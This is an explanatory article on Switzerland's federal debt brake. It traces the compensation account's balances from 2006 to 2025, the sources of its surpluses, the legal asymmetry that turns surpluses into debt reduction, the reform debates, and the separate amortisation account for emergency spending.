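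Germany therefore dealt in advance with the conflict that Article 17 leaves open, but its rules make repayment slower. Reducing a debit from 2 percent of GDP to 1 percent would take at least three years of improving conditions, and the statute sets no fixed deadline. Swiss law requires repayment of any deficit, with a three-year deadline once the deficit reaches about 0.6 percent of GDP.

The German statute also cancelled the credit that had built up by the end of 2015, during the transition period, when the borrowing limit was still well above its final level. Switzerland's 2006 reset was much the same, because most of the credit it wiped out had come from temporarily raised ceilings. In both countries, lawmakers avoided carrying credit earned under a loose limit into the period of the strict one.

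The European Union added a control account for each member state when it reformed its fiscal rules in 2024. The account records how far a country's net expenditure (public spending adjusted for items such as interest and new tax measures) departs from the path agreed for it by member governments in the Council of the EU. For countries whose debt is above 60 percent of GDP and whose budget is not close to balance, the trigger is a debit of more than 0.3 percent of GDP in one year or 0.6 percent cumulatively.

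When a government crosses either limit, the European Commission must write a report, but the next year's spending does not automatically fall. The report is the first step in a procedure that can end with the Council ordering a correction and imposing fines. The cumulative limit is about the same size as the Swiss threshold, but an EU government has to answer to the Commission and the other member states, while the Swiss Parliament has to enforce the repayment rule on itself.

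## What has the account recorded since 2003, and why?

Officials credited the compensation account for every year from 2007 to 2020. The only annual results entered since then are debits for 2022 and 2023. The results since 2007 add up to a credit of about CHF 35.4 billion, but the balance is 20.0 billion because corrections not tied to any single year's result have removed 15.3 billion.

| CHF million | Booked for the year | Other changes | Balance at year-end |
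|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | – | −6,324 | 0 |
| 2007 | 2,617 | – | 2,617 |
| 2008 | 6,210 | – | 8,827 |
| 2009 | 3,818 | – | 12,645 |
| 2010 | about 3,970 | about −1,000 | 15,614 |
| 2011 | 2,197 | – | 17,811 |
| 2012 | 1,583 | – | 19,394 |
| 2013 | 1,786 | – | 21,180 |
| 2014 | 259 | – | 21,439 |
| 2015 | 3,081 | – | 24,520 |
| 2016 | 1,489 | – | 26,008 |
| 2017 | 3,258 | −4,374 | 24,892 |
| 2018 | 2,770 | −2,099 | 25,563 |
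| 2019 | 3,134 | −927 | 27,770 |
| 2020 | 1,230 | – | 29,000 |
| 2021 | 0 | −5,500 | 23,500 |
| 2022 | −1,574 | −1,449 | 20,477 |
| 2023 | −434 | – | 20,043 |
| 2024 | 0 | – | 20,043 |
| 2025 | 0 | – | 20,043 |

The balances for 2007 and 2010 are calculated from the next year's balance and credit. The other changes for 2017 to 2019 are the differences that remain between successive editions of the federal accounts. For 2003 to 2005, the Swiss Federal Council gives the balance only as a chart in its 2013 review.

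### The gap in the first budget

Swiss politicians had deliberately waited to introduce the debt brake until the budget was balanced. The government consulted on two versions of the rule in 1995 and 1996, but decided to meet the 2001 budget target first. Between December 1997 and April 1998 it held a round table with the cantons, the governing parties, employers and unions, who agreed on a package of savings. The accounts for 2000 turned out so well that the Federal Council worried about demands for tax cuts and looser spending, and published an extra report to counter them. By the 2001 vote, the conditions for the rule seemed to be in place.

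The federal budget was balanced only as long as receipts stayed near their level at the height of the dotcom boom. When receipts collapsed in 2002, the Confederation turned out to have a structural deficit of several billion francs. The debt brake's formula could not have detected this, because a budget complies even if the receipts it forecasts never arrive. In 2003 receipts came in 7.3 percent below budget, the largest overestimate in the rule's first ten years.

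The original filter for trend GDP made the problem worse. When forecasters lowered their expectations for 2003, only about 40 percent of the revision was reflected in the cyclical factor. With the modified filter, the share is about 80 percent.

Parliament dealt with this by temporarily raising the ceiling, by CHF 3 billion in 2004, 2 billion in 2005 and 1 billion in 2006. Officials measured the results of those years against the raised ceilings, and by the end of 2006 the account showed a credit of CHF 6.3 billion. The Swiss Federal Council attributes 6.0 billion of this to the Confederation doing better than the relaxed plan required. The three increases also add up to 6 billion, so the account had mostly recorded extra permitted spending that the Confederation turned out not to need. Measured by the normal formula, the Confederation roughly broke even over the three years, with better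 results in 2005 and 2006 offsetting an overrun in 2004.

Parliament therefore reset the balance to zero at the end of 2006. If Parliament had kept the credit, the account would have started its first normal year with enough to cover three overruns as large as the one in 2003.

### Where the CHF 19.4 billion came from

By the end of 2012 the account had a credit of CHF 19.4 billion, which the Swiss Federal Council broke down by cause. Errors in forecasting receipts and the economic cycle contributed 12.7 billion, or 65 percent. Spending below budget contributed 6.3 billion, or 32 percent. Surpluses that Parliament had planned contributed 0.4 billion, or 2 percent.

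The last figure slightly understates planned restraint. When the amortisation account came into use in 2010, officials took CHF 1 billion out of the compensation account to match the deficit the extraordinary budget had run up from 2007 to 2009. The breakdown deducts this from the planned surpluses. Since 2010, officials have also booked planned surpluses to the amortisation account. But even with the billion added back, planned surpluses would make up only about 7 percent of the total.

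Most of the forecasting error came from withholding tax. The amount left after refunds began to grow in 2005, but forecasters did not recognise the trend at first and then underestimated it for several years. This is an easy mistake to make because the tax's yield fluctuates, so a trend is hard to tell from chance until it has lasted several years. By the end of 2012, these errors had added CHF 9.0 billion to the account, almost half its balance.

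Another CHF 2.9 billion came from the direct federal tax, because forecasters underestimated the boom of 2007 and 2008. In 2008 total receipts were 10.2 percent above budget. The debt brake required a surplus of about CHF 1.1 billion that year because the economy was running above trend, but the Confederation ran an ordinary surplus of CHF 7.3 billion. The difference produced the largest credit in the account's history.

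The 2009 recession then produced another large credit. The Federal Finance Administration's *Staatsrechnung 2009* shows that the rule would have allowed a deficit of about CHF 1.1 billion, but the ordinary budget closed with a surplus of CHF 2.7 billion. The result was CHF 1.8 billion better than budgeted, although Parliament had voted more than a billion in extra money to support the economy. The finance ministry's press release on the result, *Rechnung 2009* (2010), mentions withholding tax in particular, along with lower spending.

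### Were the forecasts biased?

The designers of the account expected errors in forecasting receipts to cancel out over time, which would leave no lasting effect on the balance. From 2003 to 2012 receipts were on average 2.5 percent above budget. The Swiss Federal Council found no statistically significant difference between this average and zero, and concluded that the forecasts were unbiased.

That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. With only ten observations, ranging from −7.3 to +10.2 percent, the test could hardly detect a bias of this size. On receipts of CHF 60 billion, an average error of 2.5 percent amounts to CHF 1.5 billion a year, which is enough to fill the account. About half of the variation in the errors is associated with errors in forecasting nominal GDP. The withholding tax error was unrelated to the economic cycle, and officials changed the forecasting method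 for that tax in the 2012 budget.

Some politicians suspected that the caution was intentional. When the government announced its result for 2015, The Local reported that surpluses over the previous ten years had totalled CHF 27 billion, while the budgets for those years had projected a total loss of CHF 200 million. The Socialists accused the government of using misleading figures to justify austerity. The repayment duty does give the finance ministry a stronger reason to avoid optimistic forecasts than pessimistic ones.

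But the later record does not fit a policy of deliberate pessimism. Ordinary receipts fell short of the budget every year from 2020 to 2023, according to the Federal Finance Administration's *State Financial Statements 2024* (2025). The pandemic explains part of this, though probably not the shortfalls of 2022 and 2023. A better explanation is that forecasters are slow to notice when receipts have moved to a new level, up or down. Their errors can then run in the same direction for years, so the account steadily grows or shrinks without anyone intending it.

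### Why offices leave money unspent

Underspending was more regular than the forecasting errors. In its 2013 review, the Swiss Federal Council put it at about CHF 1 billion a year, after subtracting supplementary credits and overruns, and expected it to continue.

The main reason is that item-by-item budgets encourage cautious planning. Suppose an office expects a project to cost CHF 10 million, but thinks it could cost anything from 9 to 11 million. If it asks for 10 million, it may well have to go back to Parliament for a supplementary credit and explain what went wrong. If it asks for 11 million, at worst it will have money left over, which is much easier to justify. The office cannot simply spend the remainder on something else, because each credit has a specific purpose.

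This is sensible for each office but wasteful for the Confederation, because most of these uncertainties cancel out in the total. If 1,100 items of equal size each had an independent error of 10 percent, the error in their sum would be $10/\sqrt{1100}$, or about 0.3 percent. Real budget items differ in size and some of their errors are related, so the true figure is higher. But a reserve that covers the worst case for every item will still be much too large, and that money can't be used for anything else all year.

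In 2015 offices left CHF 2.7 billion unused, or 4.0 percent of approved spending, according to the Federal Finance Administration's *State financial statements 2015* (2016). The unused share was 2.1 percent of the money approved for staff, 8.8 percent for administration and other operating costs, and 25 percent for interest.

Part of this underspending had nothing to do with caution. For example, weak value added tax receipts automatically lowered the federal contribution to disability insurance by about CHF 0.3 billion. Another CHF 0.3 billion went unspent because Switzerland participated only partially in the European Union's research programme.

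The savings on interest came partly from the accounting method used at the time. When the Confederation needs to borrow, it often sells more of an existing bond. If the bond pays 2 percent a year and has ten years left, and investors currently demand no interest, they will pay CHF 120 million for bonds with a face value of 100 million, because they get the extra 20 million back in interest payments. Officials deducted the whole 20 million premium from that year's interest spending. The account received a credit at once, but the Confederation still had to pay 2 million a year in interest for the next ten years.

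### Two good years with negative interest rates

The results for 2015 and 2016 show how far the account can depart from the underlying state of the budget. In January 2015 the Swiss National Bank stopped holding down the franc, which rose sharply. The economy grew by 0.9 percent that year instead of the 2.6 percent the budget had assumed, and in nominal terms it shrank. Even so, officials credited the account with CHF 3.1 billion, the largest amount since 2010.

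About CHF 1.9 billion of this was underspending. Most of the rest, almost 1.1 billion, came from the cyclical factor. The budget had assumed an economy slightly above trend, which required a small surplus. After the shock, the factor rose above 1 and allowed a deficit of CHF 743 million. This deficit was meant to cover the receipts normally lost in a weak economy, but there was no overall loss to cover. Total receipts came in CHF 54 million above budget because high withholding tax yields and a double payment from the National Bank offset the losses from value added tax.

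Some of those receipts also came early. With interest rates below zero, taxpayers had a reason to pay their tax bills as soon as possible and to delay claiming refunds of withholding tax. This raised receipts in the current year and lowered them in later years.

In 2016 such effects produced nearly the whole credit. The Confederation had budgeted an ordinary deficit of CHF 0.5 billion and ended with a surplus of 0.8 billion. The Federal Finance Administration's *State financial statements 2016* (2017) put the unexpected benefit of negative interest rates at CHF 1.4 billion, mostly from early tax payments and bond premiums. Without it, the ordinary budget would have closed with a deficit of 0.6 billion, still within the 0.7 billion the debt brake permitted, and the credit would have been about CHF 0.1 billion instead of 1.5 billion.

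### Corrections and overruns since 2017

In 2017 the balance fell for the first time since the reset, although the Confederation had a structural surplus of CHF 3.3 billion. Adding that surplus to the previous balance would have given CHF 29.3 billion, but the Federal Finance Administration's *State Financial Statements 2018* give a balance of CHF 24.9 billion for the end of 2017. A correction of about CHF 4.4 billion must explain the difference.

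Two smaller revisions followed. The 2018 accounts put the balance at the end of that year at CHF 27.5 billion, but the Federal Finance Administration's *State Financial Statements 2019* put it at 25.6 billion. The balance for the end of 2019 later came down by another 0.9 billion.

None of these corrections came from overspending, since all three years closed with structural surpluses. The revised figures for 2018 raise ordinary receipts by CHF 200 million and leave spending unchanged, which suggests that the corrections were made because officials had changed how they count receipts.

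The money set aside for withholding tax refunds is the most likely explanation. In 2015 a CHF 500 million increase in this provision appeared in the Confederation's income statement but not in the financing statement, on which the debt brake was then based. Today a new estimate of the refunds affects the receipts that determine the ceiling. When the government made that change, it would have had to deduct refunds that it had left out when calculating earlier credits. The figures are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

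Parliament then twice lowered the balance by decree, once in 2021 by CHF 5.5 billion and again in 2022 by CHF 1.4 billion. The Federal Finance Administration lists these reductions separately from each year's results. In 2022 Parliament also lowered the amortisation account by CHF 3.8 billion, so that year's changes look like a general restatement of the records.

Only the debits for 2022 and 2023 were real overruns. In 2022 federal tax receipts fell from 9.4 to 8.8 percent of GDP, a drop worth more than CHF 4 billion. In 2023 they recovered most of that drop, but the National Bank paid out no profit. The 2023 overrun was CHF 434 million. A National Bank payment like the one in 2025, which added CHF 667 million to ordinary receipts, would have prevented it.

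The balance fell from CHF 29.0 billion at the end of 2020 to 20.0 billion at the end of 2023. The Confederation's overspending accounts for 2.0 billion of that fall and the decrees account for the other 6.9 billion, so the balances alone make the overspending look larger than it was.

Since then the balance has not moved, as the Eidg. Finanzverwaltung's *Staatsrechnung 2025* (2026) shows, because structural surpluses now go to the amortisation account.

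### Did the rule bring down the debt?

Federal debt was CHF 124 billion in 2003, peaked at 130 billion in 2005 and fell to 112 billion by 2012. As a share of GDP, it fell from 27.5 to 19.0 percent over the same period. The Swiss economy also did well in that decade, so the debt brake may not explain the whole decline.

Most of the fall in the debt-to-GDP ratio came from growth. If the debt had stayed at CHF 124 billion, GDP growth would have lowered the ratio to about 21 percent by 2012. Growth accounts for about 6.5 of the 8.5 percentage points, and repayment for about 2. But growth alone does not explain the fall, because the debt would not have stayed at CHF 124 billion by itself. In the 1990s the economy also grew in nominal terms, though more slowly, and the ratio doubled because the Confederation kept borrowing.

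Beljean and Geier try to separate the rule's effect from the economy's by comparing how the government behaved in similar economic conditions before and after 2003. For each year they plot the structural balance against the output gap, which measures how far the economy is above or below its potential. They compare 1980 to 1989, before the rule, with 2003 to 2011, under it, and leave out the 1990s as a special case. The government did not save for worse times during the booms of the 1980s, but it ran large surpluses during the boom of 2005 to 2008.

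Leaving out the 1990s is fair to the sceptics, because including the worst decade would have made the rule look better. But the comparison rests on nineteen years and two or three booms, which the authors say is too little for robust statistics. They ask only that the debt brake get the benefit of the doubt. The surpluses of 2005 to 2008 are also weaker evidence of restraint than they seem, because much of the money came from receipts nobody had forecast when Parliament voted on the budget.

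They also describe a change inside the government that does not depend on the figures. Before the debt brake, offices submitted their requests first, and the finance minister then had to argue for cuts against six colleagues who each wanted money for their own ministries. Now the government starts from a limit on total spending and divides it up. The rule could plausibly have had an effect this way. The process would work in a bad decade as well as a good one, although it has not yet been tested in a long slump.

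According to the Swiss Federal Council, federal spending grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1993 to 2002 and by 2.4 percent a year from 2003 to 2012, so it did not slow under the rule. Economic growth rose from 2.1 to 3.1 percent a year between the same periods. A sceptic can say that this growth balanced the budget, though a defender can answer that governments usually spend more when more money comes in, and that this time the government did not.

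By a rough calculation, if the economy had continued to grow by only 2.1 percent a year after 2002, GDP would have been about 9 percent smaller by 2012, and federal receipts would have been smaller by about the same proportion. To comply with the debt brake, the Confederation would have had to find cuts or new taxes worth more than CHF 5 billion a year. It might have done so, but it faced no test of that size from 2003 to 2012.

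The cantons are a natural comparison because they shared the same economy but were not subject to the federal rule. They also reduced their debt ratios during the upswing, which suggests that growth alone did much to lower debt ratios. However, all but one of the cantons had their own fiscal rules, so they are not evidence of what would have happened without any rule.

Salvi, Schaltegger and Schmid (2020), in *Fiscal Rules Cause Lower Debt*, use a technique called synthetic control. They build an artificial Switzerland from a weighted average of other countries, choosing the weights so that its debt follows Switzerland's as closely as possible before the rule came in. Any later gap between the two is an estimate of the rule's effect. They conclude that the debt brake lowered federal debt.

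This is a better design than comparing Switzerland with its own past, because a worldwide boom or a global fall in interest rates would affect both the real and the artificial country. But it also counts everything else that set Switzerland apart after 2003 as an effect of the rule. Withholding tax receipts surged, many companies and well-paid workers arrived and helped raise revenue from the direct federal tax, and the financial crisis drove up debt in much of Europe but left Switzerland comparatively unharmed. A gap that opened before 2008 would therefore be more convincing than one that opened afterwards.

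Such a result can also be only so certain, because Switzerland introduced its debt brake only once. Researchers usually test a synthetic control by pretending that each comparison country had adopted the rule and checking whether the real case stands out. With twenty comparison countries, Switzerland can at best rank first out of 21, which would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time.

The breakdown of the account helps show how much each explanation matters. Under the debt brake, good news that officials foresee does little to reduce the debt, because it raises the spending ceiling or makes room for other spending. For example, Beljean and Geier report that lower interest costs had allowed the Confederation to spend about CHF 1 billion more on other things. Only good news that arrives after the budget vote automatically reduces the debt, because Parliament has already fixed the year's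 spending and cannot draw on the resulting credit later.

The debt brake was designed to keep the debt from growing, and it probably deserves much of the credit for that, with help from a strong economy. The debt fell mostly because of unexpected receipts and unspent money, which together made up 97 percent of the account's balance in 2012. The rule stopped Parliament from spending these windfalls later, though it did not produce them.

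Gross debt fell by CHF 5.0 billion to 98.8 billion in 2016, but mostly because the Confederation used up cash and other financial assets. Net debt, which subtracts such assets, fell by only 0.3 billion. At the end of 2024 gross debt was CHF 129.5 billion, almost as high as at its 2005 peak, mainly because of emergency spending in the pandemic. It was still only about 16 percent of GDP, compared with 27 percent in 2005, almost entirely because the economy had grown.

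## Why can a surplus in the account not be spent?

The Financial Budget Act requires the government to work off a deficit in the compensation account, but it contains no procedure for using a surplus. A surplus stays in the account, and Parliament cannot use it to raise a later ceiling.

The Confederation has already used the surpluses recorded in the account to reduce its debt, so the account holds no money. To spend them later, Parliament would have to set a spending ceiling above the one the formula gives, and the Confederation would have to borrow the money again. If Parliament released the whole current credit of CHF 20 billion this way, federal debt would be about CHF 20 billion higher than under current law.

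### What Parliament struck out in 2001

The government's original bill treated surpluses and deficits alike. According to the Swiss Federal Council's 2013 review, Article 24d of the draft law would have let a surplus lead to higher spending ceilings in later years or to lower receipts, for example through a tax cut. The government expected forecasting errors to cancel out, so a large and lasting surplus would mean that the Confederation had been stricter than intended.

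The Council of States debated the bill first, in March 2001. Its committee wanted the law to allow surpluses to be used to repay debt, and the chamber agreed, according to Benteli, Bernath and colleagues (2024), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*. The final law required only deficits to be balanced and set no upper limit on a credit. Parliament wanted to keep open the option of reducing the debt rather than only holding it steady.

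The constitution does not require this asymmetry. Parliament adopted the government's constitutional text, which was written to go with a symmetrical account, almost word for word. Sturm, Brülhart and colleagues (2017) point out in *Gutachten zur Ergänzung der Schuldenbremse* that an ordinary law could therefore restore the symmetrical account originally planned.

The 2003 change, which let unused credits count towards the balance, made the asymmetry matter much more. Parliament made the two changes two years apart, for different reasons, but together they turn habitual underspending into permanent debt reduction. Sturm and colleagues think Parliament wanted the debt to fall but probably underestimated how far it would.

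### Ten years of random errors

To see the effect of the asymmetry alone, suppose the economy is always on trend, every budget exactly meets its ceiling, and offices spend exactly what Parliament approved. The only deviations come from errors in forecasting receipts, which add up to zero over ten years. A positive error means receipts exceeded the forecast. For simplicity, the government corrects the whole balance in the next budget, although Article 17 would give it longer.

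| CHF billion | Forecasting error | Symmetrical: change to ceiling | Symmetrical: balance | Current law: change to ceiling | Current law: balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Year 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Year 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| Year 4 | 2 | −3 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Year 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Year 6 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Year 7 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
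| Year 8 | −2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Year 9 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Year 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Under symmetrical treatment, the cuts and increases in the ceiling cancel out, and both the account and the debt end where they began. Under the current law, the government cuts the ceiling by CHF 2 billion twice and never raises it. It therefore spends CHF 4 billion less over the ten years, and the debt falls by the same amount, even though the forecasts were right on average.

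The effect weakens with time because, once the account has a surplus, later bad years reduce that surplus instead of forcing a cut. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of CHF 2 billion, the expected balance is about CHF 3.8 billion after ten years and CHF 5.9 billion after twenty. The real account grew much faster, mainly because the errors were in the same direction and offices underspent every year.

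Underspending makes a much larger difference. If offices in the example also left CHF 1 billion unused each year, the balance after ten years would be 11 billion under the current law and 1 billion under symmetrical treatment.

### The options of 2013

By 2013 it was clear that underspending would continue, and the Swiss Federal Council described two ways to use it without breaking the constitution.

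The first was symmetrical management, much as in the bill of 2000. About every four years, when the government plans the legislative period, politicians would decide whether to use the available credit for higher ceilings or leave it as debt reduction. This would suit temporary priorities, because politicians might decide the opposite next time.

The second was to anticipate the underspending. If the formula gives a ceiling of CHF 85 billion and offices usually leave 1 billion unused, Parliament could approve 86 billion and expect actual spending of 85 billion. The budget would show a structural deficit, but on average the accounts would balance. The extra billion would be available every year, so Parliament could use it for permanent tax cuts or new tasks. Underspending and planned surpluses would no longer produce credits in the account, while deficits would still have to be worked off.

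The second option depends on offices continuing to underspend. If they used their full credits, the Confederation would spend 86 billion and run a structural deficit of 1 billion. In 2025, spending exceeded the budget.

The Swiss Federal Council attached three safeguards to any change:

- The new rule would have to be a permanent part of the Financial Budget Act. A special law for one occasion would undermine the idea of a fixed rule.
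- The account would have to keep a reserve against forecasting errors, for instance 6 percent of the ceiling.
- The government would cancel the credit built up so far, apart from this reserve. Spending it would reverse the debt reduction and the savings on interest.

At today's ceiling of about CHF 87 billion, a 6 percent reserve would be roughly CHF 5.2 billion, so the third safeguard would eliminate almost three quarters of the present credit. It would make more room for spending in future years but release hardly any of the old surplus.

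The Swiss Federal Council also rejected a third proposal, by the politician Martin Landolt, to save unused credits for stimulus packages in later recessions. This would have needed another account, with its own rules and a new category of exceptional spending. The government doubted that stimulus would arrive in time, because Parliament needs months to agree on it. The debt brake already permits a deficit in a recession without any new decision.

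In the end it recommended no change. It estimated that holding the debt constant in francs would free about CHF 1 billion a year compared with continued repayment, and that letting the debt grow in line with GDP would free about CHF 2 billion. Letting the debt grow would require a constitutional amendment, because it means permanent structural deficits.

### The expert group and the votes that followed

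Within three years the government was less sure, and asked the finance ministry to look at symmetrical management again. This alarmed the finance committee of the National Council, which in September 2016 proposed a motion titled "no softening of the proven debt brake", instructing the government to rule out any loosening by law. The government then appointed five experts under the economist Jan-Egbert Sturm. They included Christoph Schaltegger, who later co-wrote the synthetic control study of the debt brake, and a former director of the Federal Finance Administration.

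Sturm and colleagues advised leaving the rule alone for now. They expected underspending to fall by itself, for three reasons. Since the start of 2017, offices had been able to move money more freely within their operating budgets and carry some of it over as reserves, so they had less need for safety margins. Officials had begun to spread bond premiums over the life of the bond, which removed a large source of apparent savings on interest. And forecasters had overestimated inflation and interest rates for years, which was unlikely to continue indefinitely.

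Their main argument against spending the money was that when an office has padded its request to be safe, the money left over does not show that the country lacked a public service. Brülhart (2018), in *Schuldenbremse*, made the same point to Parliament's finance committees, describing unspent money as mainly a sign of a working administration.

Automatic increases in the ceiling could also weaken the incentive to be careful. If an office saved a million, the money would go into a common pool for other offices to spend. Sturm and colleagues thought the office might then save less.

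If large underspending persisted, the experts preferred lower taxes to higher spending, because the government had collected more tax than it needed. Refunding the tax later would be expensive to administer, and people would already have adjusted their behaviour to the higher tax. They therefore suggested waiting for a tax reform that lowered receipts, then raising the ceiling by a fixed correction so that the government would not have to cut spending by the same amount. If Parliament insisted on more spending, they wanted an automatic increase based on average underspending over at least five years.

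The Federal Council (2017) took note of the advice and postponed a decision until spring 2019. It asked the finance ministry to examine the link with tax reform. It also asked the ministry to simplify supplementary credits in some cases, so that offices would have less reason to ask for too much initially.

The Eidgenössische Finanzverwaltung's follow-up report, *Bericht zur Entwicklung der Budgetunterschreitungen* (2019), partly confirmed the experts' forecast. Leaving out bond premiums and the shares of receipts that go to the cantons and social insurance, underspending averaged CHF 1.1 billion a year from 2007 to 2018 and about 0.8 billion from 2016 to 2018. But the finance officials found no clear effect of the more flexible budgets after two years. With those items included, underspending was below CHF 0.5 billion in both 2017 and 2018, yet the structural surpluses were 3.3 billion and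 2.8 billion. Most of each surplus came from receipts that exceeded the forecasts, so a reform aimed only at unused credits would not have removed it.

Parliament, meanwhile, repeatedly voted against using the surpluses, often by narrow margins. Benteli and colleagues record the main decisions:

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Let half of future surpluses go to the old-age pension fund once net federal debt is at most 10 percent of GDP | National Council rejected it, 109 to 81 |
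| June 2018 | Rule out any softening of the debt brake | Council of States accepted it, 23 to 21, after the National Council had done so in 2016 |
| September 2021 | Study a more flexible debt brake that would allow investment | National Council rejected it, 100 to 83 |

The 2018 motion did not lead to a new clause in the law. The Bundesrat (2019) asked Parliament to close the matter, arguing that a clause forbidding changes to the rule would be purely declaratory because a later Parliament could repeal it. The government instead promised not to propose adjustments, and both chambers had accepted this by March 2021.

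The rule changed because of the pandemic, and structural surpluses now go to the amortisation account to pay off emergency debt. Sturm and colleagues had considered crediting underspending to that account but were wary, because Parliament can draw it down more easily than the compensation account and a large credit might encourage demands for extraordinary spending.

### Has the rule overshot its aim?

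Alliance Sud, a coalition of Swiss development organisations, argues that Parliament turned a brake on new debt into a way of paying off old debt. Its *Fragen und Antworten zur Schweizer Staatsverschuldung und zur Schuldenbremse* (2025) points out that Article 126 calls for income and expenditure to balance, and that voters accepted this in 2001. The official voting booklet partly supports the complaint. In it, the Bundesrat told voters that good times should lay the foundation for a reserve in bad times, which is hard to reconcile with a credit that nobody may use.

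But the booklet was describing the economic cycle, in which surpluses in good years make up for deficits in bad ones. Parliament had passed the asymmetrical law in June 2001, more than five months before the vote, though the law itself was not on the ballot. The Swiss Federal Council reads the constitutional requirement as a minimum, because Article 126 caps spending and does not forbid surpluses. On that reading, the law is stricter than the constitution requires but consistent with it.

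The critics' best example is the 2024 budget. To avoid a large deficit, the Federal Council cut legally uncommitted spending by 2 percent, or about CHF 500 million, mainly in education, the environment and development aid. Other measures saved another CHF 2 billion. Spending then came in CHF 1.1 billion below budget and receipts CHF 1.2 billion above it. Alliance Sud concludes that the cuts were for nothing. Symmetrical management would not have prevented them, because nobody knew the result when Parliament voted on the budget, but it would have let later budgets recover the money. Anticipating the usual underspending might have avoided some of the cuts.

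Economists have also questioned whether further repayment is worthwhile. Sturm and colleagues defended the rule, but they cite an analysis in which economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that a country with low debt does better to hold the debt steady and cut taxes than to keep repaying. The gain from each further repayment shrinks as the debt falls, while the taxes that fund it still distort decisions about work, saving and investment. In 2019 the IMF itself advised Switzerland to apply the rule less conservatively.

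In advice for the Social Democrats, Truger (2012) proposed a compromise in which credit above 10 percent of the previous year's spending could pay for investment by funds outside the budget, such as the infrastructure fund. At the present level of spending, this would keep almost CHF 9 billion as a buffer and release about CHF 11 billion.

Some critics go further and warn that federal debt could fall too low. Banks and insurers hold federal bonds as a safe asset, and Sturm and colleagues agree that a very small bond market could cause problems. That danger is remote at the present level of debt.

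Defenders say low debt protects the country in a crisis. Sturm and colleagues cite another IMF study, which found that bad shocks to public finances are rarer than good ones but usually much larger, so a government should reduce debt a little in normal years. Alliance Sud replies that the account held no money when the pandemic came and that the Confederation borrowed to pay for its aid. That is true, but a government with less debt can borrow more before lenders become nervous.

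The actual numbers don't give either side much support. CHF 20 billion is about 2.5 percent of GDP, so without the credit, federal debt at the end of 2024 would have been around 18.5 percent of GDP instead of 16 percent. Switzerland could borrow easily at either level, and neither is close to the point where the bond market would dry up.

Reducing the debt does save interest, but the saving is modest at present. *Kein Anpassungsbedarf bei der Schuldenbremse*, a statement by the business federation economiesuisse, credits debt reduction with freeing money in the budget. Interest on the Confederation's market debt was CHF 1.7 billion lower in 2015 than in 2006, and Sturm and colleagues attribute 38 percent of this, or about 650 million a year, to the smaller debt. Falling interest rates explain most of the rest. In 2024 the Confederation paid roughly 1 percent interest on its debt, so owing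 20 billion less saves about 200 million a year. At 3 percent it would save 600 million.

A stronger objection to spending the existing credit is that Parliament could use it to run new deficits for years. With CHF 20 billion available, it could overspend by CHF 2 billion a year for a decade without breaking the rule, but would have to cut 2 billion at once when the credit ran out. Schaltegger and Salvi (2017), in *Die Schuldenbremse lebt von der Stabilitätskultur*, call greater flexibility unnecessary and dangerous. Sturm and colleagues fear that one exception would invite requests for more.

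This objection is weaker against spending future surpluses if Parliament first cancels most of the old credit, as the Swiss Federal Council suggested in 2013. The Confederation could then spend only what it had recently saved, and the debt would stay roughly level. Refusing even that carries a political risk. Sturm and colleagues warn that people may stop supporting the debt brake if the government keeps demanding cuts and then reporting unplanned surpluses.

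## How are emergency overruns recorded and repaid?

Officials record emergency spending in the amortisation account, which has a separate rule allowing slower repayment. At the end of 2025, this account had a deficit of CHF 26.3 billion, mostly from the Covid-19 pandemic. The Confederation has until 2035 to clear it by law.

### The exemption clause

In Article 15 of the Financial Budget Act, the Bundesversammlung (the two chambers of Parliament together) named three grounds for raising the expenditure ceiling:

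- exceptional developments that the Confederation cannot control
- changes to the accounting model
- payments that bunch together in one year because of how officials book them

Only the first is about emergencies. The other two cover cases in which recorded spending jumps although the government is doing nothing new.

The minimum of 0.5 percent of the ceiling came to about CHF 430 million in the 2025 budget. The required majority of all members is 101 of 200 votes in the National Council and 24 of 46 in the Council of States, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a no vote. Parliament can use the clause when it passes the budget or when it votes on supplementary credits during the year.

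### The years without a repayment rule

Until 2010 the Confederation did not have to make up for emergency spending in later years. The exemption clause raises the spending ceiling, so that an earthquake costing CHF 5 billion does not force Parliament to cut 5 billion from regular services in the same year. Emergency spending added to the debt, while one-off receipts, which could not pay for regular spending, reduced it. As long as the two roughly matched, the debt would stay level.

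At first, extraordinary receipts and spending did roughly match. The Eidgenössische Finanzverwaltung's *Vernehmlassungsvorlage zur Revision des Finanzhaushaltgesetzes* (2008) lists CHF 12.6 billion of receipts and 13.4 billion of spending for 2003 to 2008, using budget figures for 2008. But the largest item on both sides was the same roughly 7 billion from the National Bank's gold sales, which the Confederation received in 2005 and passed on to the old-age pension fund in 2007. Another 5.4 billion of the receipts came from selling Swisscom shares, and by 2008 the Confederation had far fewer left to sell. The 2008 budget alone contained 5.2 billion of extraordinary spending, and officials expected the federal railways to need money for their pension fund.

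Debt could therefore rise even if every budget complied with the debt brake, contrary to the constitutional duty to balance income and expenditure over time. The Eidgenössische Finanzverwaltung also found that the two accounting grounds were ambiguous, and hoped a duty to repay would discourage broad interpretations. The government had planned surpluses in its 2007 and 2008 budgets to offset extraordinary spending, but no law required it to.

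### The amortisation account

Parliament added a supplementary rule to the Act, in force since 2010. Under this rule, officials debit extraordinary spending to the amortisation account and credit extraordinary receipts to it. They exclude receipts that a law reserves for a particular purpose, along with the spending those receipts cover.

If the account ends a year in deficit, Parliament must eliminate it within the next six years by lowering the ordinary expenditure ceiling. In one respect this is stricter than Article 17, which sets a deadline only for the part of a compensation account deficit above 6 percent of spending. Otherwise it is milder. Parliament decides each year how much to cut, so it can leave most of the repayment until late in the period. It can also extend the deadline in special cases, which the Act does not define. The duty is suspended while the compensation account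 is in deficit, so the Confederation never has to repay both deficits at once.

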